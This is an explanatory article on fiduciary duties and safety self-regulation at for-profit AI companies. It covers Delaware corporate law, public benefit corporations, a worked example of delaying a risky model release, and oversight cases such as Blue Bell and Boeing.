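# Fiduciary Duty and Safety Self-Regulation at For-Profit AI Companies

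## What directors and officers owe, and to whom

A fiduciary duty legally requires someone who manages another's interests to act for the other's benefit. Directors and officers owe this duty to their company and its shareholders. At a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), they also decide how long to test a model, whether to release it, and how much to spend on making it safe, and these decisions can cost a great deal of money. Few binding rules on the safety of advanced AI existed when the industry took shape, and developers have largely written their own, a practice known as self-regulation. Whether developers keep following these rules once they become expensive depends in part on company law, which determines what directors may give up for safety, what they must do, and who can take them to court.

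### Who decides what

Shareholders (stockholders, in Delaware's statutes) provide a company's capital, and their shares give them a claim on its profits and usually a vote. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board of directors, rather than the shareholders, manages the business or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors and can remove them by a majority of the voting shares, without giving a reason unless the directors serve staggered terms. The board normally appoints the officers, such as the chief executive and the head of finance, who run the business from day to day. The same person can be a director and an officer. Dario Amodei, for example, is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and sits on its board.

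This division of power is only a default. A company's founding document, its charter (or certificate of incorporation), can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing, describes such a class, which lets a trust elect most of the board. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how venture capital firms typically receive board seats and preferred shares for investing in a startup, often with the power to veto certain major decisions. The board answers to the shareholders, but these investors frequently hold most of the votes, in which case it answers to them in practice.

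Most of these rules are state law. American courts apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated, regardless of where it has its offices, and for large companies that state is usually Delaware. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* reported that 68.2% of Fortune 500 companies were incorporated there. Companies choose Delaware for its specialist court, the Court of Chancery, and for a long record of decisions that helps lawyers predict how disputes will end. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, though their headquarters are in San Francisco.

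### Care and loyalty

The duty of care is the duty to inform oneself and decide with reasonable attention. According to *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, judges look at how much time directors had, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice. Directors need only the information that is material to the decision. They may also rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and outside experts, if the company chose those experts with reasonable care. A breach requires gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful person in that position would do. A board therefore does not breach the duty if it studies its safety team's findings on a new model, questions them and approves a release that turns out to be a mistake.

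The duty of loyalty requires directors and officers to act in good faith for the company and its owners, not for themselves. A director breaches it if she votes to release a model because she secretly owns a stake in its largest customer, or if she has the company break the law because the profits will exceed the fines. The duty also requires a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that managers follow them. That requirement is the basis of the oversight claim, a suit alleging that directors or officers in bad faith failed to monitor a central risk or ignored warnings.

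Officers owe the same two duties as directors, the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Gantler v. Stephens* in 2009. Neither directors nor officers owe these duties to customers, employees or the public. Someone injured by an unsafe product may sue the company under negligence or product liability law, but cannot sue its directors for breaching a fiduciary duty to her.

Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors made a decision in good faith, on an informed basis and without a personal interest in it, and they rarely examine its merits, even if it later looks foolish. A shareholder challenging a decision must first produce facts that defeat that presumption, such as evidence that most of the directors had a personal interest in the outcome. The directors may then have to prove that the transaction was fair to the company, although Delaware's statute exempts them if informed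 directors or shareholders with no stake in the matter approved it. The rule gives a board the same protection whether it delays a product or releases it early.

Personal liability is a separate matter. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a single meeting of about two hours. Directors' insurance was already becoming scarce and expensive, and in 1986 the state legislature responded by allowing companies to adopt exculpation clauses, charter terms that remove directors' personal liability for money damages for careless decisions. Most public companies adopted them, and as Open Casebook's *DGCL § 102(b)(7) Exculpation* (2024) notes, lawsuits have since centred on loyalty.

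Exculpation was available only to directors until 1 August 2022, when an amendment extended it to certain officers (Zeberkiewicz and Greco, 2022, *Amendments to the DGCL Permit Officer Exculpation*). Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation*, no charter can excuse disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of the law or an improper personal benefit. Officers also remain liable for carelessness in any suit by the company or on its behalf. This last exception is broad, because a company's losses from a bad decision usually lead to a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf against its own directors or officers. For example, an AI developer might release a model after grossly inadequate testing and pay heavy damages to the people it harmed. If the charter had an exculpation clause, the directors who approved the release would owe the company nothing for mere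 carelessness, but the chief executive who recommended it, acting as an officer, could still be liable.

### Three legal forms

To whom a board answers also depends on the kind of organisation it governs. AI developers have used three forms, sometimes in combination.

| Form | Whose interests count | May it distribute profit? | Who can sue over the directors' conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | The company and its shareholders | Yes | The company, or shareholders on its behalf, with no minimum holding |
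| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, people whom its conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit | Yes | For a failure to balance these interests, only shareholders above a set holding; otherwise as in an ordinary corporation |
| Nonprofit (charity) | The charitable purpose | No | Chiefly the state attorney general |

The prevailing view in Delaware, known as shareholder primacy, is that directors of an ordinary corporation must ultimately promote the financial value of the shareholders' stake. The business judgment rule gives them wide discretion over how to do this. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) accept that safety-minded managers have this discretion, but argue that other legal rules and business habits still push them towards profit.

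A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*. Section 365 requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Anthropic's named benefit is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". The statute doesn't set weights for these interests, so a board that gives safety a little weight and revenue a lot has still balanced them in some sense.

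Section 365 also makes the balance hard to challenge. Directors satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares does not by itself make a director interested, so a founder with billions of dollars in stock can vote on a trade-off between safety and revenue. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to strike the balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of exculpation. If the charter has an exculpation clause, a successful plaintiff could usually get at most a court order about the decision itself, with no damages from the directors.

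The people whom the balance is meant to benefit also have no right to enforce it. Under section 365, directors do not owe a person a duty merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or an interest that the company's conduct affects. Under section 367, only shareholders who hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares can sue over the balance. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million.

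For a company of Anthropic's size, the two thresholds are very far apart. At the close of its first day on Nasdaq in November 2026, its shares stood at $97.17 and the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Two percent of that is roughly $35 billion. The $2 million alternative is about 20,600 shares, which a wealthy individual or a campaign group could buy, though they could bring a derivative suit only over decisions made while they held shares. Listing therefore made the duty to balance much easier to enforce at Anthropic. At OpenAI, which is also a PBC but has no listed shares, the full 2% applies. At both companies the right to sue belongs to investors, who have less reason than most people to object that the board gave too much weight to profit.

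The company must also give shareholders a report, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, and the company need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a company can treat the public benefit as a pretext and that none of these mechanisms would do much to stop it. The text of the statute supports their conclusion on enforcement. The statute is more useful to directors who want to put safety first, because a shareholder can no longer object simply that they gave up some profit for the public's sake.

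The sale of a company is the clearest case. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's very high offer without breaching their duties, whatever they thought of him as an owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could probably also have considered whether he would be a good owner. The scholars Engadget interviewed in early 2025 thought so, but one cautioned that no court had yet ruled on the point.

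Unlike both kinds of company, a nonprofit has no owners to whom it can pay out a surplus. It can still charge for its services, run a surplus and own a profit-making business, but its assets must remain dedicated to its charitable purpose. Its board typically chooses its own successors. The directors are free from investors' pressure, but there are also no shareholders to vote them out or sue them, which McDonnell and Rozenshtein regard as a potentially severe accountability problem.

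The state attorney general fills part of that gap. A charity's directors owe their duties to its purpose, and the beneficiaries of that purpose may be a whole city or, for OpenAI's nonprofit, all of humanity. Someone must be able to enforce those duties, but if every beneficiary could sue, lawsuits would use up the charity's money. English law therefore had the Crown's attorney general act for the public, and American states adopted the same approach. An attorney general can demand records, contest a sale of charitable assets, and ask a court to recover misspent money or remove directors. If a charity is chartered in one state and operates in another, both states' attorneys general may oversee it, as those of Delaware and California do with OpenAI's nonprofit. Fellow directors can sometimes sue as well, and courts occasionally allow a suit by a donor or someone else with a special interest.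 An ordinary citizen who believes a charity has betrayed its purpose can usually only write to the attorney general, who doesn't have to act and often has a small staff to oversee thousands of charities.

### Self-regulation and its three kinds

None of these duties specifies how much testing a model needs or which capabilities are too dangerous to release. Legislators can set such standards, or a company or industry can regulate itself by writing, applying and enforcing its own rules. McDonnell and Rozenshtein give reasons for hoping that self-regulation might work for AI: regulators know less than developers do, developers can move abroad, and governments in a military race may not want restraint. They also warn that an impressive internal structure could make regulators complacent and lead them to do too little.

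The simplest kind of self-regulation involves one firm acting alone. Several AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy that lists which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. A board can adopt such a framework under its general power to manage the company, and can later weaken or drop it under the same power. Outsiders generally have no right to insist on the old version unless the company has put the promise into a contract or misled customers or investors about it.

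An industry body can take some of that discretion away. Competitors agree on common standards, and an association they fund checks compliance and may fine or expel a member. The American film industry's age ratings work roughly like this. A board set up by the trade association rates films, and cinemas turn away children who are too young. A firm acting alone may worry that a less careful rival will take its customers, and common standards ease that worry. Their success depends much on whether the body will punish a member that pays a large part of its budget, and on whether competitors decline to join.

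In the remaining arrangement, which scholars call enforced self-regulation, companies write their own rules but a public regulator can punish violations. Most American food manufacturers must write a plan for controlling the hazards in their factories, and Food and Drug Administration inspectors check whether they follow it. The rules draw on the company's knowledge of its own process, but a regulator that does not profit from a breach decides whether to excuse it. A company can still write a weak plan, so the regulator also needs the authority and expertise to reject one.

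## Delaying a model release: what a board may weigh

Suppose an AI company's safety team finds a dangerous flaw in a finished model, and fixing it would take three more months. Releasing the model now would earn the company $2 billion more than waiting. It would also create a 1% chance of a disaster that costs other people $500 billion, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and banks. The company could pay at most $50 billion of that before it ran out of money. These figures are invented, and a real board would have to guess most of them.

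### Why the company and society disagree

A 1% chance of paying $50 billion has an expected cost of $500 million, so releasing now is worth $1.5 billion to the company. The calculation for society has to include the whole harm, whoever pays for it. A 1% chance of losing $500 billion has an expected cost of $5 billion, so society loses $3 billion from the release. The $4.5 billion difference is the expected harm for which victims would never be compensated.

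Dividing the gain by the possible loss gives the risk at which release stops being worthwhile. This is 4% for the company ($2 billion divided by $50 billion) and 0.4% for society ($2 billion divided by $500 billion).

| Chance of disaster | Value of releasing now to the company | Value of releasing now to society |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | +$1.9 billion | +$1 billion |
| 1% | +$1.5 billion | −$3 billion |
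| 5% | −$0.5 billion | −$23 billion |

At 0.2%, both would release the model, and at 5%, even a board that cares only about profit would wait. Directors' duties matter between 0.4% and 4%, where releasing the model is profitable for the company but leaves society worse off.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Limited liability makes this one larger. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but victims normally cannot take the shareholders' houses or savings, so a disaster costing $5 trillion would be no worse for shareholders than one costing $50 billion. This leads companies to spend too little on safety. At a 1% risk, removing the flaw would save the company at most $500 million in expected payments but would be worth $5 billion to society as a whole. A $1 billion safety programme would therefore look like a waste of money to the company, although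 it would prevent $5 billion in expected harm.

Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, says in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that shareholders have often made back their whole investment and more from companies that never paid for the damage they did. He cites tobacco, asbestos and opioids, and calls nonsense the common theory that shareholders profit only after their company has satisfied everyone with a claim on it. Multinationals also put risky business into separate subsidiaries to limit the assets victims can claim. If the subsidiary that released the model had only $10 billion, the company's threshold would rise from 4% to 20%.

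Strine would initially hold companies strictly liable for harm from their AI, meaning they would have to pay even without proof of fault. If a company couldn't pay, he would let claims pass up the chain of ownership to a company that could, and to individual investors if none could. Strict liability alone would not change the result in the example, which already assumes that the company pays out everything it has. Making investors liable would bring the company's threshold closer to society's, but it would also make people much less willing to invest.

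The example leaves out what customers gain from having the model three months earlier. If that were worth another $3 billion, society's threshold would rise to 1%, and the decision would be close. Strine thinks that developing AI quickly and carelessly would solve no urgent problem, but he doesn't argue for this, and a company with a promising medical model could reasonably disagree. On the other hand, some of the $2 billion might be revenue taken from competitors. That part would not be a gain to society, so society's threshold would fall.

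### The cases behind shareholder primacy

The most famous case on shareholder primacy is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford, who controlled the company, had stopped paying special dividends despite a large surplus. He wanted to build a huge new plant and cut car prices so that more people could have jobs and afford to drive. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares and had started a rival car company, sued for their dividends.

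The court said that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit, and that directors may not make benefiting the public their main aim. It ordered the company to pay about $19 million in dividends but let Henry Ford build the plant, because judges are not business experts. Ford might have avoided paying the dividends too if he had argued that cheaper cars would eventually bring in more money. Instead, his testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had already made too much.

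Delaware's best-known counterpart is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craigslist ran a website of mostly free classified ads, and its controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, had little interest in making more money from it. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004 and later began to compete with it. In 2008 the two men, acting as directors, staggered the directors' terms and issued new shares under an offer that eBay declined. According to the court's opinion, the share issue cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, just below the 25% it needed to elect one of the three directors on its own. They also adopted a poison pill, a plan to issue many cheap new shares if anyone's stake passes a set limit, which makes a hostile takeover ruinously expensive.

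The law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, records that the court upheld the staggered terms but cancelled the share issue and the poison pill. Newmark and Buckmaster had defended the pill as a way to protect craigslist's culture of public service. Chancellor William Chandler held that directors of a for-profit company cannot use a pill to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization", a passage quoted in Skadden's *The eBay Decision* (2010). *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) opens with his conclusion that the "Inc." after a company's name has to mean at least that directors who choose to run a for-profit corporation must promote its value for the shareholders.

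Chandler's decision was still fairly narrow. eBay had challenged how the directors treated it as a shareholder, not the free advertisements, and Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for them. He also reviewed the pill more strictly than he would an ordinary business decision. Directors can use a pill to keep their own jobs, so they must show that it is a reasonable way to serve a proper corporate purpose. Courts don't apply that test to a decision about when to release a product.

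*The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* argues that a duty to maximise shareholder value may still leave room for social responsibility, and perhaps even for making a social benefit the company's objective. Social responsibility fits the decision well, but a social objective is hard to reconcile with Chandler's remark about "Inc." unless the directors also expect shareholders to benefit.

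### Does fiduciary duty force a board to release?

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must seek to maximise the company's value over the long term for its shareholders, with no fixed deadline. They may consider customers, the economy and society as a means to that end. He noted that a company that does profound harm can become a pariah, and then it will not create lasting value for its shareholders.

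Laster also distinguished what directors ought to do from the test a judge uses to decide whether they did it. If the directors in the example accept the figures and expect no other benefit from waiting, they ought to release the model, because a delay would give up $1.5 billion of the shareholders' money. But the directors make the estimates, and they might expect a delay to win over cautious customers or prevent new regulation. If they think these benefits are worth more than $1.5 billion, they would conclude that waiting is better for the shareholders as well.

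A judge applying the business judgment rule would not redo this calculation. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), explains that shareholders challenging the delay would have to show bad faith or a decision so irrational that it amounted to waste. Unsafe AI can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and regulators' attention, so directors will nearly always have a plausible business reason for caution. Weiss reports that some scholars go further and regard the duty to maximise shareholders' wealth as practically unenforceable against directors who don't openly admit to ignoring it, though others dispute this.

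Directors of an ordinary corporation may therefore delay a release without breaching their fiduciary duty, provided that they study the question and have a reason connected to the company's future. They can still get into trouble by being too candid. A delay would be protected if the board recorded in its minutes that a disaster would destroy customers' trust. But the board would invite a lawsuit like the Dodges' if it recorded that the delay would cost shareholders $1.5 billion, bring them nothing in return and be purely for the public's benefit. Startups can ask investors to promise not to sue over safety decisions, but Weiss notes that such a promise would not cover a deliberate sacrifice of the shareholders' money.

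The same freedom protects a board that releases the model. No shareholder could force an ordinary corporation to wait merely because the risk was 1%, or even 3%. Corporate law adds a duty to delay only when another law already requires the delay, because directors may not knowingly break the law. Laster firmly rejected some scholars' view that a company may break the law and treat the fine as a cost of doing business, so the directors could not skip the three extra months of work if a statute required them.

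A public benefit corporation's board can be more honest about its reasons. The statute requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests, so it can give up $1.5 billion to spare the public an expected $4.5 billion in uncompensated harm. It could also weigh the same figures and release the model. Weiss writes that there are no reported Delaware suits to enforce the public side of that balance.

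A board may also have instructions to ignore shareholders' financial interests, as OpenAI's directors do when they decide questions of safety. The directors then can't count the $2 billion as a benefit in itself, and they should wait even at a 0.2% risk, although society as a whole would gain from release at that level. They would breach their duty if they released the model just to enrich the shareholders. They could still consider money indirectly, by arguing that the revenue would pay for safety research or that a delay would let a less careful company take the market. How strict the instruction is in practice depends on how readily they accept such arguments.

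Weiss concludes that special legal forms add little protection for directors who take safety seriously. Roberto Tallarita, a legal scholar who wrote about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2024, stresses that nobody can effectively enforce a social purpose in a traditional company. These views are compatible because directors who want to delay a release rarely need a special legal form, but the public has almost no way to make unwilling directors of an ordinary corporation delay one.

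### Shareholders who own a little of everything

Some investors argue that even the shareholders would want a delay. Most large funds hold shares in hundreds of companies, and a disaster caused by one would damage the others. Suppose a fund owns 1% of the AI developer and 1% of every other listed company. Its share of the $1.5 billion gain from release is $15 million. If more than a third of the $450 billion in uncompensated harm fell on the other companies, the fund would expect to lose more than $15 million on them, and it would be better off if the developer waited.

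James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, tried to turn this reasoning into a legal duty. Institutional investors, which are typically diversified, held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and he argued that the directors should manage the company for such owners. He alleged that the directors had pursued users' attention at the expense of safety. Meta's internal research had found, for example, that heavier use of Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Mark Zuckerberg and the other directors had much of their wealth in Meta, which McRitchie called a conflict of interest. If he was right, they would lose the protection of the business judgment rule and have to prove in court that their decisions were fair.

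Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that directors owe duties to a company and to its shareholders as investors in that one company. He accepted that externalities were a serious problem but doubted that McRitchie's remedy would solve it. Drawing on work by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, he pointed out that an investor who owns several competitors can gain if they all produce less and charge more. A fund with stakes in several AI developers might likewise welcome a delay simply because it protected a competitor's sales. Laster also thought that companies would leave Delaware if it tried to regulate externalities through its corporate law. Companies that agree with McRitchie can write his rule into their charters.

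CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agrees that no court can force a board to protect shareholders' other investments, but argues that the board may choose to. Boards already defer to diversified investors, for example by avoiding mergers with unrelated businesses. Such mergers make a single company safer, but diversified investors dislike them because they can spread their risks themselves. The argument persuasively describes what boards get away with. In court, however, directors would be safer defending a delay as good for their own company, since Laster's opinion allows them to consider investors' other interests only to benefit that company.

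Diversified shareholders are a weak safeguard, even as a source of pressure outside court. They have no financial reason to care about harm to people and organisations outside their portfolios, and they often lack the votes. Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta's equity but controlled a majority of its votes, and in 2022 its board opposed four shareholder proposals about harms of this kind. Weiss notes that deals involving corporate investors, such as large technology companies, supplied 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI startups in 2023. These investors often care most about early access to the technology, which gives them a reason to oppose delays.

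### What still pushes a board towards release

Money influences a startup's board more directly than fear of being sued, which explains little of the pressure on the board. Venture capitalists rarely sue founders, according to Weiss, because founders would then avoid them.

Directors and executives often receive much of their pay in shares, so they gain when other shareholders do. Meta required employees on its board to own at least $4 million of its stock, and outside directors at least $750,000. In the example, a chief executive who owns 2% of the company would be $30 million better off, on average, if the company released the model. Staff whose pay depends on sales have a similar incentive. Strine warns that these staff will dismiss talk of ethics as "phony branding" unless their pay also depends on doing things properly.

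Weiss shows how a cap on shareholders' earnings can backfire by giving them a reason to oppose a safety measure. He imagines a startup worth $100 million with two equal owners. A new safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million, so on average it adds $5 million. An uncapped owner would gain $2.5 million on average. An owner whose payout is capped at $50 million would gain nothing if the feature succeeds and lose $5 million if it fails, an average loss of $2.5 million, and may therefore vote against it. With a much lower cap of $5 million, that owner would receive the same payout either way, so even a slight concern for the public could decide the vote.

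Fundraising can put a board under pressure even if its members own no shares. Tallarita observes that AI companies need enormous amounts of capital and that investors will demand some control in return. Some investors also supply the computing power the company depends on. If the developer in the example needed new funding within the three months, investors could make an early release a condition of providing it. Weiss thinks that even directors wholly devoted to the public interest might give in if the company would otherwise fail. Giving such directors more power can also make capital more expensive, because investors may pay less for shares in a company they cannot control.

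Competition makes a delay more costly and can also make it less useful. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that one developer's caution does nothing to reduce catastrophic risk if others race ahead, and that engineers may leave for companies where they can build better systems sooner. The first argument holds if criminals would use a competitor's equally dangerous model for the same attack. It is less convincing if each model could cause a separate accident, because waiting would still remove one of the risks. A board that cites competitors as its reason to release ought to ask which situation it is in.

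A delay may also attract a takeover bid. If it lowered a listed company's share price, a buyer could offer shareholders a quick profit and plan to release the model immediately. The board could resist. Laster describes how the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, kept a poison pill in place against the wishes of some shareholders because they reasonably believed that the bid was below the company's long-term value. As in the craigslist case, judges examine such defences more closely than ordinary decisions. An ordinary corporation's board would need evidence that careful development made the company worth more than the offer, because it would not be enough to say that the buyer would endanger the public.

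The board has much less freedom once it decides to sell the company for cash. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), Revlon's directors had favoured one bidder partly to protect the company's debt holders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that once a sale was inevitable, the directors' job was to get the best price for the shareholders. Shareholders no longer have a stake in the company after a cash sale, so directors can't justify protecting others by arguing that it benefits the company's long-term value.

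Suppose one buyer offers $52 billion for the AI developer and would release the model at once, while another offers $51 billion and promises to finish the three months of safety work. If both offers are equally certain to go through, the directors of an ordinary corporation must take the $52 billion. As with Musk's offer for Twitter, a public benefit corporation's directors could probably also consider the buyers' intentions and accept the $51 billion.

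## Boeing and Blue Bell: when neglect of safety breaches a duty

The business judgment rule usually protects a board that studies a dangerous flaw and releases the product anyway. It doesn't protect directors who never tried to learn about such dangers, or who knew of one and deliberately ignored it. Shareholders can then bring an oversight claim, which is the only practical way fiduciary law penalises the directors of an ordinary corporation for an unsafe product.

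### The Caremark test

Lawyers also call these Caremark claims, after a 1996 decision about Caremark International, a health care company. The company had paid about $250 million to resolve allegations that it illegally rewarded doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about such problems reaches them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006).

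Shareholders can win by showing either that the directors completely failed to set up any system for reporting and controlling a central risk, or that they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring signs of serious trouble ("red flags"). Either claim requires bad faith, so even gross carelessness is not enough. Because bad faith is a form of disloyalty, directors who lose cannot rely on an exculpation clause.

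In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) explained why shareholders usually lose. They generally have to concede that the board had some way of monitoring the risk, such as a committee, regular reports or an outside auditor, and judges do not ask how well it worked. In *Stone*, a bank had paid $50 million over its employees' violations of an anti-money-laundering law, but the court dismissed the suit because the board had put considerable effort into compliance. General Motors' directors won a similar case even though customers had died, because the shareholders were in effect arguing that the company should have had a better reporting system.

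Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle, because a derivative suit belongs to the company and the board normally decides whether to bring it. To go around the board, a shareholder must allege specific facts suggesting that too many directors could not decide impartially, for instance because they would be suing themselves. The shareholder must do this before gaining the power to question witnesses or demand internal emails.

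### Listeria at Blue Bell

The Texas company Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. From 2009, state and federal inspectors repeatedly found hygiene problems at its three plants, including condensation dripping into cartons waiting to be filled. The company recorded five positive tests for listeria, a potentially deadly bacterium, in 2013 and ten more in 2014.

According to the shareholder's complaint, managers knew about these results but did not tell the board. Sanitation appears only once in the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings, when an executive said that an outside audit had gone well. On 13 February 2015, Texas health officials told the company they had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later but did not discuss it. Directors first heard about the problem on 25 February, after a limited recall had begun, and left the response to management.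 A month later they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive, Paul Kruse.

By the time Blue Bell recalled all its products on 20 April, eight people had fallen ill and three of them had died. The company shut its plants, laid off more than a third of its workforce and ran so short of cash that it accepted an investment on terms that diluted existing shareholders. Shareholders could sue over this financial damage.

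The Court of Chancery dismissed the case. It noted that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, used an outside laboratory and regularly briefed directors on operations, and concluded that the shareholder was only complaining that these controls had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed in June 2019. Strine wrote that following food regulations showed what managers were doing but did not show that the directors had their own system for monitoring safety. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside for the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. General discussion of operations was not enough, because managers at any company will mention operations at a board meeting.

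The ruling only allowed the suit to go ahead. At that stage judges assume the shareholder's allegations are true, and no trial tested them. The parties settled in 2020 for $60 million. That year Blue Bell also pleaded guilty to shipping contaminated food and agreed to pay $19.35 million in criminal and civil penalties.

### The 737 MAX at Boeing

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to pursue both kinds of oversight claim against Boeing's directors in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021).

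The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety. No board committee was responsible for safety, and the audit committee concentrated on financial risks. The board did not regularly discuss safety until after the second crash. Managers decided what to tell the directors and mostly reported on production and costs. Federal regulators supervised Boeing closely, but Zurn, following *Marchand*, held that meeting their requirements did not fulfill the board's own duty.

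Zurn also treated the Lion Air crash as a red flag. Directors accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe and, on the facts alleged, dealt with the crash mainly as a public relations problem. Boeing's lead director later told reporters that the board had moved quickly to address safety, which the company's records appeared to contradict. Zurn inferred from such statements that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

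The directors settled for $237.5 million in November 2021, and a judge approved the deal in February 2022, according to the Associated Press (2022). They did not admit wrongdoing. Carrier Management (2021) reported that Boeing also agreed to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair and to publish annual reports on safety improvements. It would also keep an ombudsperson for at least five years to hear concerns from employees certifying aircraft. FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* adds that the company had to appoint a director with aviation or safety experience. These changes addressed what the board had lacked, and may have mattered more for future passengers than the money.

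### Officers, and profits from breaking the law

Officers are usually the first to hear about danger. In *In re McDonald's* (2023), shareholders sued David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, for ignoring widespread sexual harassment and committing some himself. Vice Chancellor Laster held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, though theirs is normally limited to their own part of the business. They must gather information about that part, act on red flags and report serious ones to their superiors or the board, but they breach the duty only if they fail to do so in bad faith.

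The case also shows that a suit can easily fail at the next step. Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors because they had responded to the harassment once they learned of it. The board could therefore decide impartially whether to sue Fairhurst, so the shareholders lost the right to sue him on the company's behalf.

*In re Massey Energy* (2011) concerned a coal company with a long record of safety violations. An explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010. Shareholders alleged that Massey's leaders had treated safety law as an obstacle to production. Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, thought the claim was probably strong enough to proceed. He explained that Delaware allows companies to pursue profit only by lawful means, so directors who knowingly make a company break the law are disloyal to it, even if they sincerely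 believe shareholders will gain.

A safety law can therefore bind directors even when the fine for breaking it is far smaller than the gain. In the earlier example, a law requiring the three months of safety work would bind the directors even if the fine for skipping it were only $1 million. State AI safety statutes have started to create such duties. California's 2025 law, for example, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, although a company may be able to weaken its framework before a release.

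### Applying the test to an AI developer

A court would first ask whether model safety is "mission critical", Strine's term for food safety at Blue Bell. It very likely is at a company that earns nearly all its money from AI models, since a disaster could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. The argument is harder to make for Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from advertising. But Boeing also sold military aircraft and services, and the court still treated passenger safety as mission critical.

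A better objection for developers is that food and aircraft safety are heavily regulated, and that Strine wrote about a company's central compliance risks, meaning the risk that it breaks the law. Courts are much more reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee business risks. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose updates Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' systems, including those of US government agencies. Cybersecurity was vital to the company, and the full board had apparently heard nothing about it for roughly two years. But the board had assigned the subject to committees, and the shareholders did not allege that it had let the company break a law. A developer could use the same defence for a dangerous model in a state with no AI safety statute, though each law that sets specific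 safety duties weakens that defence.

The next step is to look at what reaches the board. Blue Bell and Boeing suggest what a court would look for.

| Board practice | Blue Bell, as alleged | Boeing, as alleged | What an AI developer's board could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | None | None for aircraft safety | Make a committee responsible for model safety |
| Time on the agenda | No regular discussion | No regular discussion before the second crash | Review safety on a fixed schedule and before major releases |
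| Reports from managers | None required; some good news passed on | Irregular, mostly about production and costs | Require reports on test results, incidents and staff objections |
| Response to a warning | Left to managers | Accepted managers' assurances | Question managers, take outside advice and record a decision |

Strine, writing about AI after he left the bench, recommends a committee specific to the company's industry. Boards often give all compliance work to the audit committee, whose members are chosen for their financial expertise and are already busy. He also thinks directors should see for themselves how the company's important AI systems work and keep asking until they get a clear explanation. At Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001, managers had tried to protect the company against a fall in its share price with entities funded almost entirely with its own shares,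 which would lose their value just when Enron needed them. Strine thinks directors would have noticed the problem if they had asked how the arrangement would work in practice.

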